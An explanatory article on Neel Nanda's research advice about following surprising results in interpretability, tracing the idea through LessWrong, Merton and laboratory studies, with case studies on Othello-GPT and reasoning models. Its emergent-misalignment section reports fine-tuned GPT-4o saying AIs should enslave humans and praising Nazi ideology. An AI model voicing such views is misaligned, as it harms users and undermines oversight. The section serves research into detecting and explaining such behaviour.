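# Following surprise in interpretability research: Neel Nanda's advice, its origins and its limits

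## What does Neel Nanda advise researchers to do with a surprise?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of why an AI model behaves as it does, using the model's weights and activations. In a large language model, the weights are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the model predicts text well, and the activations are the numbers the model computes with them each time it processes an input. Training produces a working system but no description of the procedure it follows, so interpretability researchers look for that description afterwards. Rob Wiblin, introducing the field on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described it as figuring out why models do what they do and how they accomplish it.

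Neel Nanda, Wiblin's guest, runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, name him as the lead of the company's language model interpretability research. He also supervises many newcomers to the field, and much of his written advice is for them.

Work on a model often begins without a clear question. A researcher may know only that chat models, which companies have trained further to hold conversations, behave differently from the original models, and may want to find out what changed inside. No single experiment can answer a question that loose. Nanda's advice about surprises is part of his broader advice on what to do in that situation.

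### The stages of a project

Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process*, a sequence of posts that began in April 2025, divides a project into four stages, each with its own aim. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem, sometimes after a long search and sometimes because a mentor suggested it. In exploration, the researcher has no hypothesis to test yet and aims to gain information. Understanding starts once the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. The researcher then aims to become convinced one way or the other. In distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims, strengthens the evidence until it would persuade a sceptical outsider, and writes the work up.

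Nanda uses chat models to illustrate the difference between exploring and testing. A researcher might start exploring with a broad question, such as what changes during chat training, or with only a hunch that something about chat models must be interesting. By the understanding stage, the researcher has a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. According to Nanda, most of the work goes into discovering that *where* a model stores information is a question worth asking. Turning that question into a precise hypothesis is often easy afterward.

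He uses the division to explain why junior researchers get stuck. They believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring, so they think they should have a goal and an obvious next experiment, and feel bad because they have neither. Nanda tells them this is normal. In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, he adds that researchers will often spend more than half of a project trying to work out what is happening and what their plan is. He offers no data for that figure, which comes from his experience of research and supervision (more than twenty papers by the spring of 2025), and he warns that the whole framework may not generalise to other people.

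The stages also overlap. A researcher may find an anomaly, a result that the current explanation does not account for, while testing a hypothesis or even while writing the paper. Nanda advises going back to exploring for a while when this happens, and he stresses that doing so is not a failure.

### How to explore

A researcher without a hypothesis still has to choose the next experiment. Nanda suggests choosing by the rate of learning, and asking often, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" He favours running many quick experiments over searching for the best one, because early in a project it is much easier to estimate how long an experiment will take than how informative it will be. He also wants researchers to shorten the time between having an idea and seeing its result, for instance by trying code on a small model first and by keeping results in a form that they can plot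 in any way they think of. He recommends plotting the same data in several ways. Where the experiments allow it, he suggests making a new plot every few minutes, and pausing to look for something faster before any experiment that will take more than half an hour.

Nanda thinks feeling stuck is largely a matter of skill, and he gives newcomers a list of things to try. They can read the model's outputs and any reasoning it writes before answering, change the prompt, or read examples from the dataset. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some property corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. If they have no ideas, they can set a timer for five minutes and write down whatever they are curious about. These steps don't require a theory, and they build what Nanda calls surface area, a broad, hands-on familiarity with a problem from which questions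 and hypotheses arise.

Nanda recommends keeping a document of highlights for the most interesting results, separate from the ordinary research log, to make connections easier to spot. An odd result may seem unimportant until the researcher sees it next to another one recorded a week later.

When an explanation begins to look plausible, Nanda advises researchers not to start testing it at once, but to ask first whether any anomalies remain unexplained and what else could have produced the same results. He thinks exploration fails mainly through a lack of imagination at this point, when researchers become attached to one or two ideas and miss what is going on. He argues that the textbook picture of hypothesis testing is misleading here because it assumes that researchers can list all the hypotheses. In his view, they should normally keep most of the probability on "something I haven't thought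 of yet".

An example with invented numbers shows why that reserve matters. Suppose a researcher considers only two explanations, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. An experiment then produces a result that had a 5% chance if A is true and a 5% chance if B is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05), which is still 0.5, so the researcher has seen something very unlikely without changing their mind. Now suppose the researcher had given A and B only 0.2 each, had kept 0.6 for explanations not yet thought of, and had estimated a 30% chance of this result if one of those were true. The total probability of the result is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.20, and the probability of the unlisted explanations rises from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9, which gives the researcher a strong reason to look for a third explanation.

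The 30% is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody can really say how likely a result is under an explanation that nobody has stated. Nanda considers explicit numbers overkill in most cases. He uses Bayesian thinking mainly as a reminder to ask which hypothesis made an observation more likely, not just whether his favourite one predicted it.

A surprise raises the probability of every explanation the researcher hasn't thought of, including dull ones such as a bug in the code or a slightly wrong prompt format that has degraded the model's answers without anyone noticing. The researcher still has to decide whether a particular surprise is worth spending an afternoon on.

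### Which anomalies to pursue

Nanda relies on research taste to make that decision. He uses the term for the trained judgement that guides all the open-ended decisions in research, where no obvious procedure yields the right answer. This is broader than its usual meaning, the ability to pick good problems. During exploration, taste is largely the ability to tell an interesting anomaly from noise, or to judge whether a surprising result feels like "a key insight or a distracting artifact".

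Nanda is candid about how this feels to him, but the feeling is not very easy to copy. He describes visceral excitement at some results, and boredom or a flinching away from mess at others. He tends to be excited by unexpected structure, and by results that suggest follow-up experiments or touch on a curiosity he already has. Follow-up experiments are probably the most useful of these signs for other researchers, who can check whether an anomaly suggests any. The liking for structure can help or mislead, because a researcher who flinches from ugly results may ignore one that matters.

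Nanda treats the feeling of surprise as fallible. In his account, intuition is one of four parts of taste, along with conceptual knowledge of the domain, a sense of which problems in the field are important, and enough conviction to persevere. Conceptual knowledge can support a gut feeling or overrule it. Someone who knows how a language model moves information from one word to another can explain why a result is odd, rather than only notice that it is, and can therefore say what would have to be true for the result to be real.

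Nanda also thinks taste is mostly learned, and he compares learning it to training a neural network that starts out with poor settings and needs a great deal of data. Because the data come slowly, he advises researchers to learn more from each case by writing down a prediction before an experiment, checking it, and asking afterwards what surprised them. He recommends the same exercise with mentors. Before asking whether a result is interesting, the student should guess what the mentor will answer and why, then look into any difference between the guess and the answer. Such a surprise exposes a gap in the student's own judgement rather than anything about the model, and Nanda considers it some of the most valuable training available. He also says that researchers can get feedback on how they read a single plot within minutes or days, while feedback on their choice of problem can take months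 or years. A newcomer can therefore expect to get good at spotting anomalies well before getting good at choosing projects.

This advice is awkward for beginners. Nanda tells researchers to follow their curiosity while exploring, and says that in the long run exploration should feel like play. But he also says that this requires well-calibrated intuitions, which beginners lack, and that people tend to acquire conviction long before they acquire correct intuitions. His answer is that newcomers should practise following their curiosity anyway, expect it to lead them astray at first, and study what happened when it does. In the meantime, they have to make many of the decisions they will later make by taste by asking the question about information per unit of time, which is a cruder guide but one they can use from the first day.

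### Why a surprise needs an expectation

Nanda does not write in his three posts on the research process that surprise is the most informative lead a researcher can have. That view is an interpretation of what he says about anomalies, curiosity and unexpected structure, and it is a slightly stronger claim than he makes in any of those passages. His sequence had no separate post on exploration as of March 2026, when it consisted of an overview and posts on mindsets, taste and writing papers. None of the twenty posts he published on the forum LessWrong, alone or with others, between mid-June and early December 2025 is mainly about exploration, though the guide for newcomers has a passage on practising it.

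His most direct statement comes from an older podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which he described three ways he works. Sometimes he has a guess about what a model is doing and runs experiments to confirm it. Sometimes the experiments go so well that he worries about wishful thinking and tries to disprove his own hypothesis. Sometimes he is confused by a system, and plots things or follows his curiosity without much direction. He said this last mode had been the most productive for him and that his biggest insights seemed to come from it.

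He then said that people underestimate how far hypotheses can drive the work. The interviewer objected that Nanda had insisted several times on an earlier podcast that a researcher must be willing to be surprised, which sounded like the opposite. Nanda replied that both were true. A hypothesis helps researchers start on a problem they otherwise wouldn't know how to approach, but they must then be able to stop and admit that they are confused or have found evidence against it. He preferred someone who can come up with four guesses in five minutes to someone who comes up with none. He thought two might be ideal, and added that both guesses would probably be wrong.

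His reason was that someone with no idea of what is going on will find it hard to tell when a result is surprising, and that spotting such results is often "one of the most productive things you can do" in research. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since a surprise is an observation that one had considered unlikely. A person with no expectations about a plot cannot be surprised by it, however strange it would look to an expert.

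His example was a small network he had studied as it learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network represented the numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities. He had not expected that at all, and he concluded that a researcher must be able to notice when a model solves a problem quite differently from the way a human would. Expectations mattered as much in his follow-up to a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, which started from a linear probe that should have worked but did not.

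Nanda's larger aims have changed since that interview. In 2023 he said he was deeply convinced that models are comprehensible and that one should be able to go inside and find the structure. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he describes his team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that show whether an insight is true and useful. Shah and Farquhar report that the team changed course after sparse autoencoders, its favoured technique at the time, gave mostly negative results on practical tasks. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts that a person can hope to interpret. Nanda's advice to explore did not change. In the September 2025 guide he already rejects complete reverse engineering as the goal, but he still advises newcomers to gain surface area.

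In 2023 Nanda asked for four hypotheses in five minutes, and in 2025 he told junior researchers not to worry about having none. The two pieces of advice may conflict less than they seem to, because the hypotheses that junior researchers feel guilty for lacking are the large kind, on which someone might stake a project. For exploration, the guide recommends a much quicker process of guessing what is going on, running a short experiment to test the guess, updating one's picture of the problem, and guessing again. Most of these guesses will be wrong, but each gives the researcher a definite expectation to compare with the next plot.

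## Where does the idea come from?

The forum LessWrong had a norm about surprises, "notice confusion", long before Nanda gave advice on research. The norm owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, and to his essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), which describes a small failure of his own.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was in an online chatroom when someone asked for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and the pain was getting worse. The story confused Yudkowsky. He had read that paramedics in New York always had to take homeless callers to the emergency room, even people who called repeatedly just to get somewhere warm, because the ambulance company risked a lawsuit if they didn't. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about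 symptoms that alarmed him, and the doctors had been right every time. So he answered that if the paramedics had said it was nothing, it must be nothing. The explanation felt "a little forced" to him even then. The man later reported that his friend had made the story up.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had had all the information he needed and had thrown it away. In his view, a belief is useful because of what it rules out. If someone believes that paramedics take everyone with chest pains to hospital, a report that they left a patient at home counts against either the belief or the report. Once he had stretched his beliefs to fit the report, they would have fitted the opposite report just as well, so he could learn nothing from them about what paramedics do.

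The argument is based on probability. The probabilities a person assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to one, so expecting one outcome more means expecting the others less. Someone who can explain every outcome equally well after the fact has made no prediction.

The sense of strain is therefore evidence that something is wrong, and Yudkowsky wishes it came as a siren and a neon sign reading "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong". He thinks people override it because believing takes less effort than disbelieving. He cites as support a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which three experiments suggested that understanding a statement includes believing it at first.

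The sign leaves out the possibility that the model is sound, the story is true and something unlikely has happened. Paramedics do sometimes break their own rules. How much weight the feeling deserves depends on how much more often it accompanies false stories than true ones. A single anecdote isn't enough to establish that, especially one that Yudkowsky tells because the feeling turned out to be right. The first commenter under the essay similarly objected that people remember the correct hunches they ignored better than all the hunches that were wrong, and added that the same quiet strain leads some people to expect the worst all the time.

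This case also differs from Nanda's in that heeding his confusion would have saved Yudkowsky from an error but taught him nothing new about medicine. The Center for Applied Rationality, in *elementary skills my dear rationalist*, illustrates the more productive kind of case with a detective story. A storm has been going all day, and the detective realises that the papers in the room should already be wet, unless someone opened the window only recently. She steps aside just before a club lands where her head had been. Her observations were all correct, and the conflict between them led her to something she hadn't known. A researcher looking at an odd plot doesn't know at first which kind of case it is, since the cause may be a bug in the code or something new about the model.

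### Surprise and confusion

LessWrong's *noticing confusion* page defines the skill as noticing the quiet sense that "something is off" when what we see differs from what we expected. This definition doesn't distinguish surprise, when an observation is merely improbable, from confusion, when no available explanation fits it.

Someone who rolls four sixes in a row with an ordinary die may be surprised, because the probability is 1 in 1,296, but they know how it could have happened. If the die shows a seven, they are confused, because they don't know how that could have happened. Confusion can also arise without a new observation, when two existing beliefs turn out to conflict, as Yudkowsky's belief about ambulance rules conflicted with his trust in medical judgement. It can also outlast surprise, since a researcher who has seen the same strange plot ten times no longer finds it unexpected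 but may still be unable to explain it.

Vazard and Audrin point out in *The noetic feeling of confusion* that confusion can make people give up on a task in frustration, although researchers have recently argued that it also motivates effortful inquiry. Nanda's reassurance to junior researchers that it is normal not to know what is happening can be read as an attempt to encourage them to investigate rather than give up.

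### Can people practise noticing it?

In 2014 a LessWrong user called Whales counted the times they noticed they were confused. The idea came from cognitive-behavioural therapy, in which a patient may press a wrist counter each time a certain thought occurs. Whales pressed a counter on a phone after noticing an unresolved conflict between their beliefs. Simply not understanding something didn't count, nor did a confusion that had cleared up by the time Whales became aware of it. Most of the counts came from demanding academic work, but some came from ordinary life, including one that saved a batch of cookies from a recipe with the wrong baking time.

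Whales recorded about 150 counts in 35 days, a little over four a day. By the third week the weekly average had risen by one standard deviation, or roughly one extra count a day, and it stayed at least that high in weeks four and five. Whales calculated that, if nothing had really changed, the chance of one week's average being more than a standard deviation above the mean would be about 0.16, and the chance of three such weeks would be 0.16 cubed, or 0.0041.

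A commenter pointed out that this calculation treated the mean and standard deviation from week one as exact, although they came from only seven days of data. The commenter simulated 100,000 five-week periods in which the underlying rate never changed. In 8,296 of them, weeks three to five all exceeded the threshold calculated from week one, which gives a probability of 0.083, about twenty times the original figure. A standard test for an upward trend gave 0.076. Whales accepted the correction.

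Even a convincing rise would have shown little about whether people can train the skill. Whales was the only participant, had no comparison group, and admitted wanting a good result for the post. The first two weeks may have been unusually poor. Whales may also have got better at remembering to press the button rather than at noticing confusion, though Whales doubted this. Most importantly, the count didn't measure whether noticing more conflicts led to better work. Whales wrote that none of the conflicts counted had turned out to be unimportant, and one reader took this to mean that irrelevant confusion doesn't exist. The remark is weak support for so broad a claim, because Whales both decided what to count and judged its importance.

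Teachers have found the skill hard to pass on. One who runs workshops on thinking writes in *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"* that he left noticing out of recent workshops because it takes a while to pay off and many people at first find it disorienting, overwhelming or pointless. Instead, he had participants write down their train of thought while solving a hard puzzle and review it afterwards. He guesses that this is 40% as good as noticing and needs little training. Nanda's advice to write down a prediction before each experiment similarly replaces a subtle feeling with a record that the researcher can check.

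### How close is the link to Nanda?

Nanda knew this tradition. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel, whose hero often reminds himself to notice that he is confused. He later spent time on LessWrong, whose list of posts about noticing includes his 2020 post *The Skill of Noticing Emotions* and several of the forum's older essays.

Still, his posts on the research process don't cite the norm, so its influence on his advice is a plausible inference from what he read and where he writes. But a researcher could have picked up the habit from almost any good laboratory, because scientists were recommending it long before LessWrong existed.

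### The remark that Asimov may never have made

The best-known version of the idea is a remark that people usually credit to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, that the most exciting phrase in science is not "Eureka!" but "That's funny". Nobody has found it in his work. Zimmer (2006) reports in *Asimov Quote?* that members of a science-fiction newsgroup who were usually good at tracing quotations looked for the source in 2001 and did not find it. Someone suggested an essay in the collection *The Edge of Tomorrow*, which contains Asimov's essay "The Eureka Phenomenon" but not the remark. Zimmer traced the remark to collections of daily quotations from 1987. O'Toole (2023) reports in *The most exciting phrase in science is not 'Eureka!' but 'That's funny'* that Steven Cooper, who compiled a comprehensive bibliography of Asimov, also knew of no source in Asimov's writings.

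Morris (2015), in *Eureka/ That's odd*, found an older passage that comes close, in a fragment of a text from about 1965 that didn't reveal the author. It describes the popular picture of a scientist who cries "Eureka!" or, more modestly, notices what others have ignored and mutters "That's odd." The next sentence begins "To be realistic, however", and Morris took the author to be disputing the picture. If Morris was right, the muttering scientist was already a cliché by the mid-1960s.

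Other versions have a clearer origin. The Marginalian (2012) quotes a 1950 book by the pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge, who told researchers to "look out for the unexpected" and supported this with stories about famous scientists. One came from Charles Darwin's son, who wrote that everybody notices striking and frequent exceptions, but that his father had a special instinct for seizing on slight ones that seemed unconnected with his work.

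Stories like these are poor evidence of how often following an exception succeeds, because they come from people who succeeded, and biographers have little reason to record the exceptions that wasted someone's year. The chemist Roald Hoffmann is more careful in *That's Interesting*, an essay in *American Scientist*. He says that many anomalies are unimportant and others are just experimental mistakes, so researchers have to learn to tell which are worth following. He describes two similar molecules, one containing rhodium and the other iridium. Rhodium sits directly above iridium in the periodic table, so chemists would expect the molecules to have the same geometry, but a rectangle in the structure was oriented differently in each. Anne Poduska, the student who had found the structures in the literature, made the puzzle part of her doctoral work.

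### Merton's three conditions

In a 1948 essay on how empirical research shapes theory, the sociologist Robert Merton had already proposed a way to distinguish among surprising observations. He was writing about serendipity, the discovery of something valuable that one wasn't looking for. In his account, an observation that starts a new theory or extends an old one has to be unanticipated, anomalous and strategic. An unanticipated observation is a by-product of research on another question. An anomalous one conflicts with accepted theory or other established facts, which makes the researcher want to explain it. A strategic one has implications for a more general theory.

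Merton's example came from a study of a housing development he called Craftown. Parents of young children there went out to more meetings than they had before moving, and said this was because Craftown had more teenagers who could babysit. In fact it had far fewer teenagers for each young child. The finding was unanticipated because the researchers hadn't been studying babysitters, anomalous because it contradicted what the parents sincerely believed, and strategic because it bore on how social ties affect perception. Merton suggested that the parents knew and trusted more of their neighbours' teenagers, which made suitable babysitters seem more plentiful.

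"That's funny" covers only the first two conditions. The observation must also be strategic, which researchers can test before they spend an afternoon on an odd result by asking which more general belief would have to change if the result were real. Hoffmann's molecules pass this test because they cast doubt on a rule that chemists use to predict the shapes of many other molecules. A stray spike on a single plot might not change any general belief, even if it is real.

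The test is easier to apply in hindsight than at the time. Merton acknowledged that whether an observation is strategic depends on the observer, who needs the right theory in mind to see the general point in a particular case. Several chemists in the early 1770s, for example, must have had oxygen-enriched air in their vessels without knowing it. A newcomer who can't name a belief the observation would change may have found something trivial, or may not yet know enough to see why it matters.

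### What working scientists do with unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied what people do with surprising results, including results that led nowhere. In a 1993 experiment, summarised by Global Cognition, students used a simulation to investigate how certain genes work and got results their hypothesis hadn't predicted. None of the students who kept looking for evidence for that hypothesis found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the unexpected results tended to find it. However, the students chose their own approach, so the ones who changed goals may simply have been better at the task.

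Dunbar also studied real laboratories, where he recorded meetings, interviewed the scientists and read their grant proposals and draft papers. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed his recordings of 12 weekly meetings, four from each of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. They coded each finding by whether it matched what the scientists had predicted, then looked at how the scientists explained it.

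The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) went against the prediction. Unexpectedness is therefore a poor guide on its own, since a scientist in these laboratories who dropped everything for each unexpected result would do so more than half the time. The high rate also suggests that many of the predictions were loose guesses, so "unexpected" here covers everything from a mild disappointment to a real shock.

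The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, looking for problems such as a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only the other 27. In interviews, they said they suspected the method because they knew how often experiments go wrong. That is a good reason, although the habit resembles a bias that psychologists often find, in which people protect their theories from awkward evidence.

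The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 results, sometimes with the same method and sometimes with a modified one or with similar control conditions. The unexpected finding recurred in 84 cases. The scientists gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these and methodological ones for 33, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%.

| Stage | Unexpected results | Scientists blamed the method | Scientists offered a theoretical explanation |
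|---|---|---|---|
| When first observed | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After the finding recurred | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

About a third of the surprises that the scientists followed up ended with a theoretical explanation. That figure includes any explanation the scientists believed, whether or not it was right, and it comes from three successful laboratories in one field. It is still more informative than the stories about Darwin, because it takes into account the surprises that led to nothing.

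In the same paper, Fugelsang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether repetition has this effect. They told 32 students about a red pill and gave them a plausible reason, an implausible reason or no reason to think it would make patients happy. The students then saw 40 patients one at a time and, after every ten, rated how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. When the data showed a strong effect that contradicted the theory, the students discounted the data at first. By the fortieth patient, the theory no longer significantly changed how much weight they gave to the data.

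Scientists in the laboratories scrutinized results much less when the results matched a prediction, and typically went straight to the next planned experiment. But a wrong incubation temperature can produce an expected result as easily as an unexpected one, so a scientist who looks for errors only after a surprise will miss the errors that seem to confirm the theory.

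## What has following a surprise led to in interpretability?

Nanda wished that researchers would publish how they reached a result as well as the result, so in 2023 he wrote up his notes on one project, including the dead ends. The project began with a surprise in someone else's paper.

### The Othello project

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

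Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for the best linear probe on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer neural network, got only 1.7% wrong. They also altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board.

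Nanda accepted that the model tracked the board, but he wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that something "felt off". His best guess was that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can find. A non-linear probe can work out an answer that the model has not computed. So either the model stored the board in a non-linear form, or it stored something simpler from which the probe calculated the colours. Nanda leaned towards the second explanation, though he thought the successful edits were moderate evidence for the first.

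The anomaly was strategic in Merton's sense, because a non-linear representation of the board would have contradicted many of Nanda's beliefs about how to reverse-engineer a network. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was using a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought the representation was non-linear.

The core work took Nanda about 20 hours over two and a half days. He had no clear next step, so he played some Othello to get a feel for it, plotted how each layer affected the predicted moves, and got stuck. He then plotted the attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads drew only on moves of the same parity as the current one, which all belonged to one player because the players alternate. This was the first clue to the answer, but Nanda didn't notice that it mattered.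 He says he didn't really know how to interpret the moves at that point, so the pattern probably didn't violate any expectation he had.

He made progress with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. He settled for this comparison after giving up on a more principled one as too hard. The square he called C0 was a legal next move in the first version but not in the second. He then copied neurons, the individual units of the network, one at a time from the first run into the second. Copying neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of the difference in the model's score for C0. But the model didn't depend on that neuron, because damaging any single neuron he tested in the first run had little effect.

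Nanda found the 75% so striking that he dropped everything else to study that neuron, even though the question felt too narrow to generalise. He didn't pursue another oddity. In each of the original runs, one neuron in the last layer pushed very strongly against C0, and both of these neurons became much weaker when he copied in neuron 1393. He guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it to develop backups. He moved on without checking the guess because he didn't think the oddity was very interesting, and the project succeeded without an answer.

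To find out what neuron 1393 responded to, Nanda looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, on which it was most active. In some of them D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the reverse was true. The pattern became consistent only when he swapped the colours on alternate turns. The neuron was active when D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held the current player's. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a player who moves to C0 in that position traps the disc on D1, which makes the move legal.

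Nanda then realized that linear probes might fail because the game is turn-based, and the model might represent "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. He was inclined to check many more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he trained a linear probe on the new hypothesis straight away, and it worked.

If Nanda was right, the original linear probes had to fail. Let *m* be +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *c*, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c*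 < 0, which add to give *c* < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so the probe fails even if the model stores *m* and *t* perfectly. A two-layer probe can combine the two signs, and Nanda suspects that the original one had learned to do so.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more carefully. Their linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99.6% of squares right at its best layer, while a linear probe for black and white never did better than 75%. They could also change the model's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction to the activations. Measured against the legal moves on the new board, the model's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. They again found the kind of head that Nanda had passed over, with some heads attending only to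 the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

The same work produced a new surprise. Late in the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, so it cannot always be using the board to find them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts, which would be easier once few squares are empty. The broader finding has held up in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

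Nanda warns against generalising from this one project and thinks he "got pretty lucky". He later said he had tried similar fast projects with much less success.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, got a surprising result by asking a model about itself. They had been studying whether a model can describe behaviour it learned from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In a low-priority experiment left over from that project, Betley fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. While trying out the fine-tuned model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. He writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code.

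The model rated itself 40 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), much lower than the original GPT-4o rated itself. A model's low rating of itself is weak evidence, so Betley's colleague and wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested testing its behaviour by asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but they kept going and asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and at some point it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

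Betley lists several points at which the team might have missed the effect. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, it would have been very weak. The final wording of their question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asks it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing even one. Betley doesn't remember his original wording, but he knows he didn't ask it a hundred times. He thinks the team was very lucky, and suggests that one lesson is probably the LessWrong norm of "noticing you are confused".

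*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported and named the effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiments, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and no comment on the flaws. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score how harmful the answers were. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was higher for the newer GPT-4.1, at about 50%. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4o's rate was only 5.9% on a larger set of questions, so the result depends heavily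 on what the researchers asked.

The controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching, and the effect did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, and not just on the code.

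Later researchers looked for the cause inside the models. According to Betley and colleagues, a group that included Nanda found a "misalignment direction" in the activations and could reduce the bad behaviour by removing that direction. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger in training and was then active on unrelated questions. These results suggest that training on insecure code strengthens something general that the model had already learned about bad characters.

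Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They used the model's activations *before* fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more evil the answers became after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. They also compared the misalignment directions from different datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

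The comparison of directions is good evidence against a single direction shared by all such models. The correlation is weaker evidence. The researchers averaged scores over groups of similar questions and reported the layer with the strongest relationship, so distance probably predicts the answer to any one question less well than −0.73 suggests. A persona feature that became more active on questions close to the training data would produce the same pattern. There may also be more than one effect to explain, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

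Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the effect. The distance measure came later, from people who already knew about the effect and were trying to explain it, but it may still make the next such result less surprising.

### The word "Wait"

Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, supervised by members of Nanda's team, wanted to know what this training adds to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes a short history, which it calls "stylised", of how their work began.

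They took text written by a reasoning model and compared the two models' predictions at each token (a word or piece of a word). They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over every possible next token *x*, where *P* and *Q* are the two models' probabilities. If one model gives "Wait" a 60% chance and the other gives it 1%, the divergence is about 2.1, treating all other tokens as a single outcome. If the models give it 90% and 85%, the divergence is about 0.01.

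The large differences turned out to be rare and fell mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model drops one line of thought and tries another. When Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at backtracking too. This suggested that the base model could already do the individual steps of reasoning but was bad at judging when to do them.

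To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences of the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds and trained a steering vector for each, a direction they could add to the base model's activations to make it reason in that way. The base model then generated the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

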